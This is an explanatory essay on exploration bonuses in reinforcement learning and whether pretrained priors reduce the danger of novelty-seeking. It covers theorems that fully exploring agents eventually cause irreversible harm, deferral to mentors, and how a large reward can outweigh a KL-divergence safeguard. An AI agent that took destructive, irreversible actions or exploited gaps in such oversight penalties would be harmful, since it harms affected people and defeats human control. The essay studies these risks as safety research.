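# Whether pretrained knowledge makes novelty-seeking exploration less dangerous in capable agents

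## Exploration bonuses, pretrained knowledge and what makes exploring dangerous

Novelty-seeking exploration trains artificial agents by rewarding them for reaching situations they have not met before. Researchers developed it mostly in video games and simulated mazes, where agents began with no knowledge of the world and a fatal mistake meant a restart. Many current agents instead run on large language models, which learn from an enormous amount of text before they take any action, including a good deal about what is dangerous. That knowledge might make novelty-seeking safer, but it might also come with enough competence for agents to explore settings where mistakes do more harm.

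### Rewards for reaching something new

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the basic loop: the agent receives an observation from its environment, its policy (a rule for choosing actions) selects what to do, and the environment responds with the next observation. Training changes the policy so as to maximise the expected sum of rewards,

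$$V_\pi(s_0)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

where $s_t$ is the state, meaning the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action and $R$ is the reward.

The method needs some reward to learn from. If a game changes the score every few seconds, random actions will soon earn a reward. But if the only reward requires one exact sequence of twenty moves, with four options for each move, a random player finds it about once in a trillion attempts. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports this problem in a simulated maze of nine rooms, where the agent earned one point for reaching the goal at the far end and nothing otherwise. Agents with only that reward did not find the goal in any trial. Agents that were also rewarded for surprising observations typically learned to reach it every time.

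The reward for surprise is an intrinsic reward, which an agent receives for its own learning or experience rather than for completing a task. It is called an exploration bonus, $i_t$, when it is added to the task reward, $e_t$, so that the agent maximises the sum $r_t = e_t + i_t$.

The simplest bonus comes from counting visits. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, give as an example an algorithm by Strehl and Littman, which uses

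$$i_t=\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s_t,a_t)}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of times the agent has taken that action in that state, and $\beta$ is a constant that sets the strength of the bonus. After one hundred tries, the bonus is a tenth of what it was after one. The formula uses a square root because the uncertainty of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so the bonus tracks how much the agent still has to learn. A bonus that falls off as $1/N$ shrinks too fast. Bellemare and colleagues cite a proof by Kolter and Ng that no such bonus can guarantee near-optimal behaviour.

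Counting breaks down when the same state almost never recurs, which is the normal case for camera images and screens. Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with a pseudo-count. They trained a model that assigns a probability to each screen, and compared the probability $\rho$ before the agent sees a screen with the probability $\rho'$ just after:

$$\hat{N}=\frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}.$$

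If seeing a screen once raises its probability from 25% to 40%, the pseudo-count is 1, meaning the screen was nearly new. If the probability rises only to 26%, the pseudo-count is 18.5. An agent with this kind of bonus learned to get through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game full of traps on which most earlier agents had scored close to zero.

A prediction-error bonus does without counts altogether. The agent trains a model $f$ that predicts what will follow from an action, and it earns the error of the prediction,

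$$i_t=\lVert f(s_t,a_t)-\phi(s_{t+1})\rVert^2,$$

where $\phi$ turns the raw observation into a shorter list of features. The error is large where the agent has little experience and shrinks as experience accumulates.

In random network distillation (RND), the prediction target is arbitrary. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, froze a neural network with random weights and trained a second network to imitate its output on every observation the agent collected. The bonus is the imitation error, $\lVert \hat{f}(x)-f(x)\rVert^2$, where $f$ is the frozen network and $\hat{f}$ is the imitator. Neural networks do better on inputs that resemble their training data, so a large error means that the agent has seen little like $x$ before. Agents trained on the bonus alone found more than half of the rooms in Montezuma's Revenge, and the best agent trained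 on both the bonus and the game's own reward often found 22 of the 24. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) points out that RND spreads its bonuses unevenly over states at the start of training, before any experience could justify the differences, and proposes replacing the single frozen target with a random distribution of targets.

### The noisy-TV problem

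A prediction-error bonus rewards an agent for encountering whatever it fails to predict, including things that cannot be predicted at all. The standard example is a television showing static. Watching never makes the next frame more predictable, so an agent that maximises surprise has no reason to leave. Burda and colleagues tested this in their curiosity study by adding a television to the nine-room maze, along with an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, though in long enough runs some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently.

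The problem is that two kinds of uncertainty produce the same prediction error. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data and shrinks as more arrives, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world, which more data does not remove. RND removes part of the problem because its frozen network always gives the same output for the same input, so the imitator's target is not random. But each frame of static is still a new image to the imitator. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) places RND among the methods that need massive amounts of data before they filter out noise reliably, and describes robust exploration around such distractions as an open problem.

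Their own remedy follows older work that rewards learning progress, the drop in error from one round of training to the next. If $e_n$ is the model's error on some event and $e_{n+1}$ is its error after one more piece of information, the reward is $e_n-e_{n+1}$. The reward for static is close to zero because the model predicts it as badly after training as before. Hou and colleagues train a second network to estimate what the previous version of the model's error would have been, then subtract the current version's error. Under simplifying assumptions about the noise, they prove that this reward is zero exactly when the model has learned nothing.

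Learning progress can separate random outcomes from learnable ones, but neither it nor any other bonus described so far separates harmless outcomes from harmful ones. A robot that falls down a staircase may learn a great deal from the fall, and a learning-progress bonus would then reward it for falling.

### Danger as the loss of a way back

This gap is hard to see in video games, because an agent that dies can start again. In their curiosity experiments, Burda and colleagues removed the signal that marks the end of a game, so that dying became "just another transition to the agent, to be avoided only if it is boring". The agents still learned to avoid dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well, so it gave them little reward. This protection came from the restart, and an agent in a world without restarts would not have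 it. The bonus may even be high at the moment of death. When Burda and colleagues plotted an RND agent's bonus over one game of Montezuma's Revenge, several of the spikes fell where the agent lost a life.

People can repair many harms, but exploring becomes dangerous in a stronger sense when it leads to an irreversible state, one from which the agent or the people affected cannot return to their earlier situation. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash by driving well later. The definition includes the people affected because they can be harmed irreversibly even when the agent is not. A software agent that publishes someone's private messages still works and can go on exploring, but nobody can make the messages private again.

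Much of the theory of exploration excludes such states by assuming that the environment is ergodic, which *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines to mean that from any state some policy leads to any other. In an ergodic environment the agent can eventually undo every mistake, and even a crude rule like favouring rarely visited states has strong guarantees. Most physical systems are not ergodic, and exploring them this way tends to break them. Moldovan and Abbeel contrast these algorithms with a novice learning to fly a model helicopter, who first lifts it barely off the ground and puts it down again, and for a long time stays low enough that switching off the motor still lands it safely.

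The assumption that every state can be reached from every other is hard to do without. *Achieving $\epsilon^{-2}$ Sample Complexity for Single-Loop Actor-Critic under Minimal Assumptions* (2026) briefly proves that, if it fails, no algorithm learning from one unbroken run can keep visiting every state. A run that kept returning to two states would contain a path from each to the other, so it is impossible if either path is missing. In such an environment, an agent that insists on trying everything will eventually take an action it cannot reverse.

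Averages can conceal the door. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, describe a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps through a crowd, where on each trip there is a 1% chance that somebody destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. Per trip, the direct route looks better, at about 89 points against 80. But a robot that always takes it has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 trips, and on average it makes 99 deliveries in its life, worth 8,910 points. The robot on the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip and keeps going. (Baumann and colleagues also use a stricter definition of an ergodic environment, under which every fixed policy, and not merely some policy, must settle into one connected set of states. For exploration the weaker version is the relevant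 one, since it concerns whether a way back exists.)

For exploration to be safe, the agent must also know the way home. Moldovan and Abbeel describe two equally likely worlds in which the route home leads through different states. A route exists in both worlds, but setting out is unsafe because the agent cannot tell which route to take. So they count an exploration policy as safe at level $\delta$ only if a single return policy brings the agent home from wherever it stops with probability at least $\delta$, averaged over the agent's uncertainty. Two agents in the same place can therefore face different risks because one of them knows more.

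### What a pretrained model brings

An agent that starts with none of this knowledge has to get it by acting. Plaut and colleagues reduce the difficulty to a choice between two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can only find out which is which by trying one, and a wrong choice is permanent, so no learning method can guarantee a good result without some further assumption. Their solution is to let the agent ask a mentor for help. A smaller body of work they identify instead gives the agent knowledge in advance, such as an exact list of the actions that cause catastrophe.

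Pretraining also supplies advance knowledge, but it is less exact. A pretrained prior is the set of expectations about the world that a model has from its training data before it acts in a given environment. A language model that has never touched a particular company's servers was still trained on many accounts of what happens when somebody deletes a database without a backup. The resulting expectations are far from an exact list of catastrophic actions, and they may be wrong, or right but without effect on what the agent does. Still, they can provide what Moldovan and Abbeel considered critical for safety, which is information about an action before the agent has tried it.

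How much the prior can influence depends on the pretrained model's role in the agent. *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Schoepp, Jafaripour and colleagues, 2025) surveys systems that combine reinforcement learning with pretrained language models or with models that also process images. In some, the pretrained model is the policy and chooses every action, either after further training on the task or with its weights frozen and only its prompt changing. In others, it is a planner that proposes sub-goals, sometimes one at a time with feedback on whether the last one succeeded, as in the robotics system SayCan. It can also supply the reward, by writing the code that computes it or by scoring the agent's behaviour directly. A few systems use the model to simulate consequences, as KALM does by generating imaginary sequences of events. Of these roles, this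 one comes closest to checking a step for harm before taking it.

The prior can also enter through the representation of states, where it affects what the agent treats as new. When Burda and colleagues computed prediction errors on raw pixels, the agents did badly in every environment, probably because small irrelevant details dominated the error. A pretrained network can supply better features, and *Spatial Graph Attention and Curiosity-driven Policy for Antiviral Drug Discovery* (2021) describes running RND on pretrained features of molecules. This is a much weaker use of prior knowledge than the others. It may stop an agent from treating a change of lighting as a discovery, but the bonus still has no term for any damage the discovery does.

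So an agent can contain a pretrained model and still explore blindly, seeking only novelty without predicting whether a new state will be useful or harmful. In directed exploration, the agent chooses what to try by predicting what it will learn, gain or damage.

### Two hypotheses about the same drive

A novelty drive is a disposition to seek new states for their own sake, which an exploration bonus rewards. Instrumental information-seeking means finding things out because the knowledge helps with another goal, so the reason to seek it ends when the agent no longer needs the knowledge for that goal. An observer who sees only that an agent is reading through an unfamiliar file system cannot tell which of the two it is doing.

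The danger of exploring depends on how many new states the agent enters, what share of them are harmful, and how severe the harm is, with irreversible harm being the most severe. The experiments with exploration bonuses measured the number of new states and very little else. Counting rooms is a sensible way to score an agent in Montezuma's Revenge, where restarting the game undoes any harm, but it doesn't measure what share of the new states are harmful or how severe the harm is.

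One hypothesis is that pretrained knowledge makes a novelty drive less dangerous. The agent predicts which unfamiliar states are harmful and avoids them, so a smaller share of the new states it visits are harmful. If it recognises the worst ones most easily, which is plausible given how much people write about disasters, the harmful states it still visits are also less severe on average. The agent may visit more new states in total, since it wastes less time on walls and static, but on this view most of the additional ones are harmless.

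The opposing hypothesis is that total harm can grow as agents become more capable, even if knowledge lowers the share of new states that are harmful. A capable agent has greater reach, meaning its skills and access let it bring about a larger set of states. An agent without knowledge or skill spends most of its time failing in small ways near where it started. A capable agent gets further and reaches more new states, and some of the states that only skill can bring about are in systems where errors do serious or permanent damage. The two hypotheses disagree about whether the harmful share falls fast enough to offset the growth in the number of new states and the severity of harm.

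## Why exploring without prior knowledge runs into irreversible harm

### Ten commands, one of them fatal

In an invented example, a software agent can run ten commands that it has never tried, one of which erases everything on the machine, including the agent. Its only reward is a count-based bonus, worth 1 for the first run of a command and less for each repeat. The agent therefore picks at random among the commands it has not yet tried. It has a 50% chance of running the fatal command within five tries and is certain to run it within ten. The harmless runs do not help it avoid the fatal one, because the bonus does not depend on what a command does.

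Now give the agent an estimate $p$ of the chance that a command is fatal, and set the cost of the damage at 50. The expected gain from trying a command is

$$1-50p,$$

so the agent tries it only if $p$ is below 0.02. For this to be useful, $p$ has to differ between commands. An agent that knows only that one of the ten is fatal must put each of them at 0.1. The expected gain is then −4, so it tries none, which is safe but leaves it as ignorant as before. An agent that has read the manual might put the fatal command at 0.9 and the others at 0.001. It runs nine commands and leaves the tenth alone.

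The estimate may be wrong. If the agent estimates $p$ at 0.05 for a harmless command, it never runs the command and misses a bonus of 1. It also never discovers the error, because only running the command would correct the estimate. If it estimates $p$ at 0.01 for the fatal command, the expected gain is 0.5, and it erases the machine just as the agent without an estimate did. Even with accurate estimates, the risk adds up, as it does for the delivery robot on the direct route. A command with a true $p$ of 0.01 passes the test, but an agent that keeps running such commands will eventually hit a fatal one. Whether it should run them depends on whether 50 is the right penalty for losing everything, and the designer has to set that penalty beforehand.

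*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) shows that surviving a real chance of death makes a Bayesian agent more confident that its environment is safe. Such an agent starts with a probability for each world it might be in and updates those probabilities on what it observes. Suppose it gives even odds to a world where unfamiliar commands are harmless and a world where each has a 10% chance of being fatal. Its $p$ is therefore 0.05, too high for it to explore for the bonus, but its job forces it to run some unfamiliar commands anyway. After it has survived 14 of them, $p$ falls below 0.02 and it begins to explore for the bonus as well. The update is correct given the starting odds, but in the dangerous world about 23% of such agents survive 14 commands, and all of them then start taking extra risks.

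### What exploration bonuses did in games

The bonuses that researchers tested in games contained no estimate of harm. Burda and colleagues found that once their RND agents had collected every game reward they could reliably get in Montezuma's Revenge, the agents often kept interacting with dangerous objects. They jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers saw similar behaviour in another Atari game, Pitfall!.

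Their tentative explanation is that dangerous states are hard to reach and so may be rarer in the agent's experience than safe ones. An RND bonus stays high for states the agent has rarely encountered. Their plot of one agent's bonus fits this, because eight of its labelled spikes occurred at narrow escapes from an enemy and four at lost lives. If the explanation is right, a novelty bonus may push an unskilled agent towards danger, because such an agent does not stay long in dangerous states, which tends to keep them rare.

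The curiosity-only agents, by contrast, avoided death because it returned them to a familiar start. In the Atari game Breakout, for example, a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, and the remaining pattern grows more complicated as play continues. When the agent runs out of lives, the game restores the full wall, which the agent has seen many times. According to Burda and colleagues, the agent tries to stay alive because the broken wall is more interesting than the full one.

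These two findings are compatible because the same kind of novelty bonus can draw an agent towards a dangerous skull, where its surroundings are unfamiliar, and still lead it to avoid dying, which puts it in a familiar place.

The second half of that depends on restarts, which make what follows death familiar and let the agent die often enough to learn this. Most of the RND experiments ran 128 copies of the game at once, for a total of 1.97 billion frames. Without restarts, an agent dies once, before it has learned anything about what comes next. If it wrecks a system and survives, it faces a broken system that it has never seen, and a novelty bonus may well reward that.

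Burda and colleagues also found that RND agents trained only on the bonus discovered more rooms when their stream of bonuses carried on into the next game than when a game over ended it. To explain why, they imagine a player, Alice, attempting a tricky manoeuvre to reach a suspected secret room. If a game over meant that she would never enjoy anything again, she might become overly cautious, when the only real penalty is the boredom of replaying the opening. Treating death as a minor setback makes sense in a game, but where nothing can be restarted, death does end all future reward, and the same caution is not excessive.

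Even an agent that foresees its own death will not necessarily avoid it. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* treats death as equivalent to a state with zero reward forever, so an agent avoids death if its rewards are positive and seeks it if they are negative. Exploration bonuses are positive, so they give an agent some reason to survive, but only once it can predict which action would be fatal.

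### A theorem about agents that must try everything

The games don't show what happens to an agent that keeps exploring when it can't restart. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves, roughly, that if an agent explores enough to be sure of eventually doing as well as it can in any environment, that exploration will almost surely destroy or incapacitate it.

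In their setting, each reward lies between 0 and 1 and the agent goes on acting forever. The environment can be any process whose probabilities a computer program could calculate, including one that changes over time or never repeats a state. The value $V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})$ is the reward that policy $\pi$ can expect in environment $\nu$ after the history $h_{<t}$. It gives less weight to the distant future, and Cohen and colleagues scale it to lie between 0 and 1. $V^*_\nu(h_{<t})$ is the value of the best possible policy from the same point. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment,

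$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})\to 0\quad\text{with probability 1}.$$

A weak version requires only that the average of this gap over time approach zero. Suppose the agent chooses between two slot machines, one that pays out two-thirds of the time and another that pays out one-third of the time. The strong version requires the probability that the agent picks the better machine to approach 1, while the weak version lets it keep returning to the worse machine as long as the share of its choices spent there approaches zero.

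This is a lenient standard because it compares the agent with the best policy from its current position. An agent at the bottom of a pit counts as optimal if it does as well as any agent could from there. Plaut and colleagues object to such standards because, in their problem where one action leads to heaven and another to hell, an agent that has gone to hell counts as a success, since nothing it does there makes any difference. A stricter standard, low regret, requires the agent to do nearly as well as was possible from the beginning. Cohen and colleagues note that agents built for low regret in ergodic environments were already well known to fall into traps when there are any. Their result is stronger because it shows that even meeting the lenient standard is fatal.

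*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes an idealised agent, Inq, that meets the standard. Inq considers exploratory expeditions of every length and is more likely to follow one when it expects to learn more about which environment it is in. There is only a finite amount to learn, so its probability of exploring falls towards zero. It could still explore infinitely often, as an agent does if it explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$.

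The theorem also needs an assumption about the true environment, which Cohen and colleagues call No Heaven. It excludes any course of action whose value approaches 1, which would mean near-maximal reward for almost all of the future that counts. Maximal reward may still turn up again and again, just not nearly all the time. Without the assumption, an agent that had reached heaven could stop exploring and lose nothing. (For the asymptotically optimal agents already known, including Inq, the result holds even without it.)

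The "Try Everything" lemma follows from these premises. If a recognisable situation keeps recurring, then with probability 1 a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will start from that situation and carry out every finite-length plan that a program could specify, each of them infinitely often.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent runs some command $n-1$ times and then never again, although it keeps getting the chance. Imagine a second environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the command has run $n$ times, and from then on gives the maximal reward forever. A program could produce this environment, so it is among those in which the agent must eventually do well. The agent never runs the command for the $n$th time, so its experience is the same in both environments. In the second one, running the command once more has value 1, while by the No Heaven assumption the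 value of the agent's own policy stays below 1 by some margin. The agent falls short by that margin every time it could run the command, forever. So it is not asymptotically optimal in the second environment, which contradicts the premise. Since $n$ could be any number, the agent must run the command infinitely often. An induction extends the argument to longer plans, because an agent that keeps completing the first $m-1$ steps of a plan keeps arriving at the point where one more step might lead to maximal reward forever.

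The theorem follows quickly. Let $E$ be any event, and suppose it stays accessible, meaning that some recognisable situation keeps recurring from which a fixed plan would cause $E$ with probability at least $\varepsilon$. By the lemma, the agent carries out this plan infinitely often. After $n$ separate attempts, the probability that $E$ has not happened is at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n,$$

which goes to zero. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a thousand, a thousand attempts leave a 37% chance that $E$ has not happened, and ten thousand attempts leave about 0.005%. So every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. For weakly optimal agents Cohen and colleagues prove nearly the same thing, with the difference that the situation has to take up a lasting share of the agent's time.

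If $E$ is the agent's own destruction, either the agent is destroyed or it loses the ability to cause its destruction with even a small probability. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. They argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its normal abilities before it could no longer destroy itself, whereas a chess program that cannot destroy itself has lost nothing. The theorem holds for any event, so it also covers harm to people. If an agent with this guarantee can publish somebody's private messages, it will eventually do so unless a safeguard removes that ability.

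### The premise that nothing can be ruled out

The proof depends on the imaginary second environment. The agent has to allow for the possibility that erasing a disk for the thousandth time will bring paradise, even though the first 999 times did not, because the guarantee covers every computable environment and the agent can rule none of them out in advance. One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. It bothered him that he could not settle the question and might be missing out on a great deal, but he thought it unlikely and never tried, whereas an agent with a guarantee of eventual optimality would have to jump.

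People reject nearly all such possibilities without testing them, as a reader pointed out under *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a forum post introducing the paper. The reader suggested that if we know the laws of physics will not change tomorrow, we can get optimal results without exhaustive exploration. Cohen's only quibble about the laws of physics was that we are merely "pretty sure" of them, but he answered that under more realistic kinds of uncertainty we still have to give up some knowledge or risk destroying ourselves. This seems right but incomplete. In the example of the ten commands, good knowledge settles the cases where $p$ is close to 0 or 1. The dilemma remains for commands near the threshold, though there may be far fewer of them.

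Cohen and colleagues illustrate the alternative with a Bayesian agent that can stop exploring. The agent has two actions. Action 0 always pays 0.5. Action 1 pays nothing before some unknown step $i$ and pays 1 from then on, or else it never pays at all. The agent starts with probability 1/2 that action 1 never pays, and gives each possible starting step $i=0,1,2,\dots$ the probability

$$\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}.$$

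So there is a 1/4 chance that action 1 gives a reward from the beginning. Each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before it.

An agent that always takes action 0 has a value of 0.5. Suppose it tries action 1 once at the start instead, and goes back to action 0 if that fails. With probability 0.25 the attempt succeeds and the agent gets 1 forever. With probability 0.75 it loses one step's reward and then gets 0.5 forever, which is worth $0.9\times 0.5=0.45$. In total,

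$$0.25\times 1+0.75\times 0.45=0.5875,$$

which beats 0.5, so it should explore.

Now suppose the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every starting step up to 100. By Bayes' rule the probability that action 1 never pays rises to 102/103, leaving 1/103 for all the later starting steps together. Trying once more is worth at most

$$\frac{102}{103}\times 0.45+\frac{1}{103}\times 1\approx 0.455,$$

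which is less than 0.5, so the agent stops exploring. If action 1 in fact starts paying at step 150, the agent will go on collecting half of what it could have had and never find out. It is therefore not asymptotically optimal, and it does not have to try everything.

Nothing in this example is dangerous. The agent stops exploring because each attempt gives up half a point and has become very unlikely to lead to a higher reward. Suppose we add an invented danger, a chance $q$ that the first attempt destroys the agent and leaves it with no reward. Exploring is then worth $(1-q)\times 0.5875$, which exceeds 0.5 only while $q$ is below about 15%. After the failure at step 100, the agent would not explore even if $q$ were zero.

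So a prior can exempt an agent from the theorem, but the agent then loses the guarantee of eventual optimality. If it refuses to test some possibilities, it will be wrong forever in the worlds where those possibilities are real. That is a good trade if such worlds are far-fetched, as when a person never jumps off a roof to test whether they can fly.

Giving up the guarantee does not by itself make an agent safe, though. In the same forum discussion, Wei Dai asked why the paper did not simply recommend Bayesian optimality over asymptotic optimality. Cohen replied that one cannot say much in general about how far a Bayesian agent will explore, because that depends on its prior, and almost any policy is Bayes-optimal under some prior. In the two-action example, an agent considering only one more attempt should explore whenever it sees more than a 1 in 11 chance that action 1 has begun to yield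 reward. A prior that kept this chance above 1 in 11 would keep the agent exploring no matter how often it failed, and its calculations would still be correct.

### Does the theorem apply to pretrained agents?

The result about asymptotically optimal agents does not apply directly to language-model agents, because nobody has shown that such an agent is asymptotically optimal across all computable environments, and there is little reason to expect it. Training rewards a language model for doing well on text and tasks like those in its data. No part of that process makes it repeat a destructive action, such as erasing a disk, a thousand times to check whether the outcome eventually changes.

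Pretrained agents also have finite lives, and the theorem gives no time by which the harm must occur. Suppose an agent explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, and each exploration has a one in a thousand chance of killing it. It explores infinitely often, so over an infinite life it dies with probability 1. But in its first billion steps it explores only about 21 times on average, and its chance of having died is about 2%. (This schedule explores too rarely to secure optimality in every environment, so an agent that met that standard might die sooner.) A result about the limit can therefore be of little use for predicting the risk to an agent that runs for an afternoon. We don't need the theorem to see the danger to the agent with ten untried commands, because it is at most ten tries from the fatal one.

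In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study long but finite runs of an agent that can ask a mentor what to do and never sees how risky its own choices are. They measure success by multiplying the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round, because an agent with a low average risk can still be unlikely to survive. For example, if the risk is 1/2 in the second round, 1/3 in the third and so on, the average risk goes to zero, but the probability of surviving to round $T$ is only $1/T$. They prove that in the worst case an agent either keeps asking the mentor at a steady rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could avoid one with certainty.

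Their positive result needs two further conditions. The mentor's policy has to come from a family simple enough to learn where mistakes do no lasting damage. And knowledge has to carry over between similar situations, a condition Plaut and colleagues call local generalisation. If $\mu(x,a)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action $a$ in situation $x$, and $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, they require

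$$|\mu(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu(x,\pi^m(x'))|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

In words, the action the mentor would take in a similar situation $x'$ must be nearly as safe in $x$ as the action the mentor would take in $x$ itself. The constant $L$ limits how quickly safety can drop as the situations become less similar. Under both conditions, the agent's total shortfall against the mentor and its rate of asking for help can both go to zero as the run gets longer.

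This condition describes fairly well what pretraining would have to provide. A model that has learned which situations are alike can apply a warning about one command to a similar new one. But the condition can fail in ordinary cases, such as a delete command with one misplaced space, which looks almost identical to the correct command and may erase something entirely different. Covering such cases requires an $L$ so large that the inequality gives no useful bound. The worst-case theorem does not establish how often a pretrained agent will meet them, so that would have to be measured.

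Cohen and colleagues' result still implies that no developer can promise an agent that will eventually find the best policy in any world and also avoid irreversible states, unless something other than the agent's own caution keeps those states out of reach.

### Leaving the exploring to a mentor

In the forum post, Cohen's advice about exploring is "Don't do it," and he recommends having a person or some trusted entity do it instead. Mentee, an idealised agent that he and his colleagues define in the 2020 paper, works this way. It lets a mentor, who might be a human, choose its actions when it explores, and otherwise takes whatever action its current beliefs favour.

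The difficult part is deciding when to hand over. Mentee does so with probability

$$\beta=\sum_{m}\sum_{k<m}\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\min\left\{1,\frac{\eta}{m}V^{\mathrm{IG}}_{m,k}\right\}.$$

Here $V^{\mathrm{IG}}_{m,k}$ is how much information Mentee expected, $k$ steps ago, to gain from $m$ steps under the mentor's control. This includes information about both the environment and the mentor's behavior. The constant $\eta$ sets how readily Mentee explores. The weights $1/(m^2(m+1))$ add up to 1, so $\beta$ cannot exceed 1.

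Cohen and colleagues prove that $\beta$ goes to zero and that Mentee's value eventually at least matches the mentor's. Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so it can gain only finite information. If $\beta$ kept returning above some fixed level, Mentee would keep gaining substantial amounts of information forever and exceed that limit. Once Mentee can accurately predict the results of following the mentor, it will detect when its own plans do worse and change them. The proof assumes that the mentor's true policy is among those Mentee considers possible, but it doesn't require the mentor to be good at the task.

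They also tested a version of Mentee in a simulated ten-by-ten grid. Some squares contained dispensers that gave 1 point three-quarters of the time, and others contained traps that took away 30 points per step forever. The mentor had the traps' locations and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee scored higher than its mentor and higher than three asymptotically optimal agents, including Inq, all of which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The comparison somewhat favors Mentee, because its mentor already had the information that the other agents had to discover. Still, it shows that an agent may need little help when its mentor has the right information.

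Mentee is guaranteed to explore as safely as its mentor. But Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the proof does not rule out Mentee generalising badly and entering a fatal state while following its own plan.

### How far a model of human records resembles a mentor

A pretrained model might seem to offer Mentee's arrangement without the wait, since its training data already record what many people did in many situations. These records are better than a mentor in one respect, because they also describe what happened to people who did the wrong thing, and often explain why. Mentee sees only the actions its mentor chooses, so it never learns why the mentor avoids a particular square.

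Otherwise, the records are not much like a mentor. A mentor responds to the agent's current situation, while the records describe other machines at other times. Many of the people in the records were also careless, and Cohen and colleagues stress that handing exploration over to a mentor makes sense only if the mentor can be trusted not to cause the harm in question.

Actions that people have never taken pose a harder problem. Cohen and colleagues discuss another way to use a mentor, letting the agent act while the mentor vetoes dangerous actions, which they think is better if the mentor can recognise the danger. But they suggest that in complex environments, mentors may avoid some very dangerous sequences of actions only because the sequences are complicated and unfamiliar, and might not recognise the danger if an agent proposed one. Such mentors protect the agent by happening not to take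 these actions themselves. The same actions are missing from human records. A model could treat their absence as a warning, but a novelty bonus would reward it for trying them.

*RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) examines a common safeguard that runs into this problem. The designers penalise an agent for departing from a trusted policy, using KL divergence, a measure that grows as the agent's choices become less likely under that policy. If the trusted policy is that of a real person who would never take some action, the penalty for taking it is infinite. In practice the designers have only a model that imitates the person, and the model gives some probability even to actions the person would never take. If that probability is one in a thousand, the penalty for taking the action is at most $\ln 1000\approx 6.9$, and a large enough reward will outweigh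 it.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* proposes a pessimistic imitator, which gives an action little or no probability unless it is confident that the person might take it. The agent then avoids anything the person might never do, not just what the person is known never to do. This closes the loophole, but the agent may often have no acceptable action and need to ask a human.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) takes the same idea further by describing an idealised agent that has a mentor. With a probability as close to 1 as its designers like, the agent avoids causing any event of a specified kind that has never happened before. Nobody has to tell it which events are bad, and it still performs at least as well as its mentor. The paper offers no practical algorithm except for very simple sets of possible worlds.

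An agent can have a novelty drive and still avoid everything unprecedented, because a state can be new to the agent without being new to the people whose records trained it. A command that the agent has never run may appear in thousands of manuals and accident reports. A novelty bonus that counts only the agent's own visits would still reward running the command, but the agent could use the records to estimate the $p$ that determines whether it should. For a state that nobody has reached, the records can provide only analogies.

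## How pretrained knowledge steers a novelty-seeking agent

### What players lose without familiar cues

Most people who start an unfamiliar video game already expect spikes to hurt and ladders to lead somewhere. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much these expectations help players by removing them. They built a platform game resembling Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player must fetch a key and take it to a door. The game restarts whenever the player touches a pink enemy, jumps on a spike or falls below the lowest platform. Players knew to finish as quickly as possible, but nobody told them the goal.

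Dubey and colleagues then redrew the game several times without changing its underlying structure or shortest route, and a different group of 120 people played each version. One version showed every object as a plain coloured block. Another gave the objects misleading appearances, so that enemies and spikes looked like coins and ice cream. A third hid the objects among decoy blocks. A fourth filled the empty space with textures like those of the platforms and ladders, which made it hard to see where the character could stand. A fifth did the same and also gave each platform and ladder its own texture, so players could not apply what they had learned about one ladder to the next.

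| Version of the game | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Different states visited | Deaths per 1,000 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 | 1.1 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 | 1.0 |
| Objects shown as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 | 1.5 |
| Empty space textured like platforms | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 | 1.5 |
| Objects with misleading appearances | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 | 1.5 |
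| Textured space, and no two platforms alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 | 1.3 |
| Objects hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 | 1.7 |
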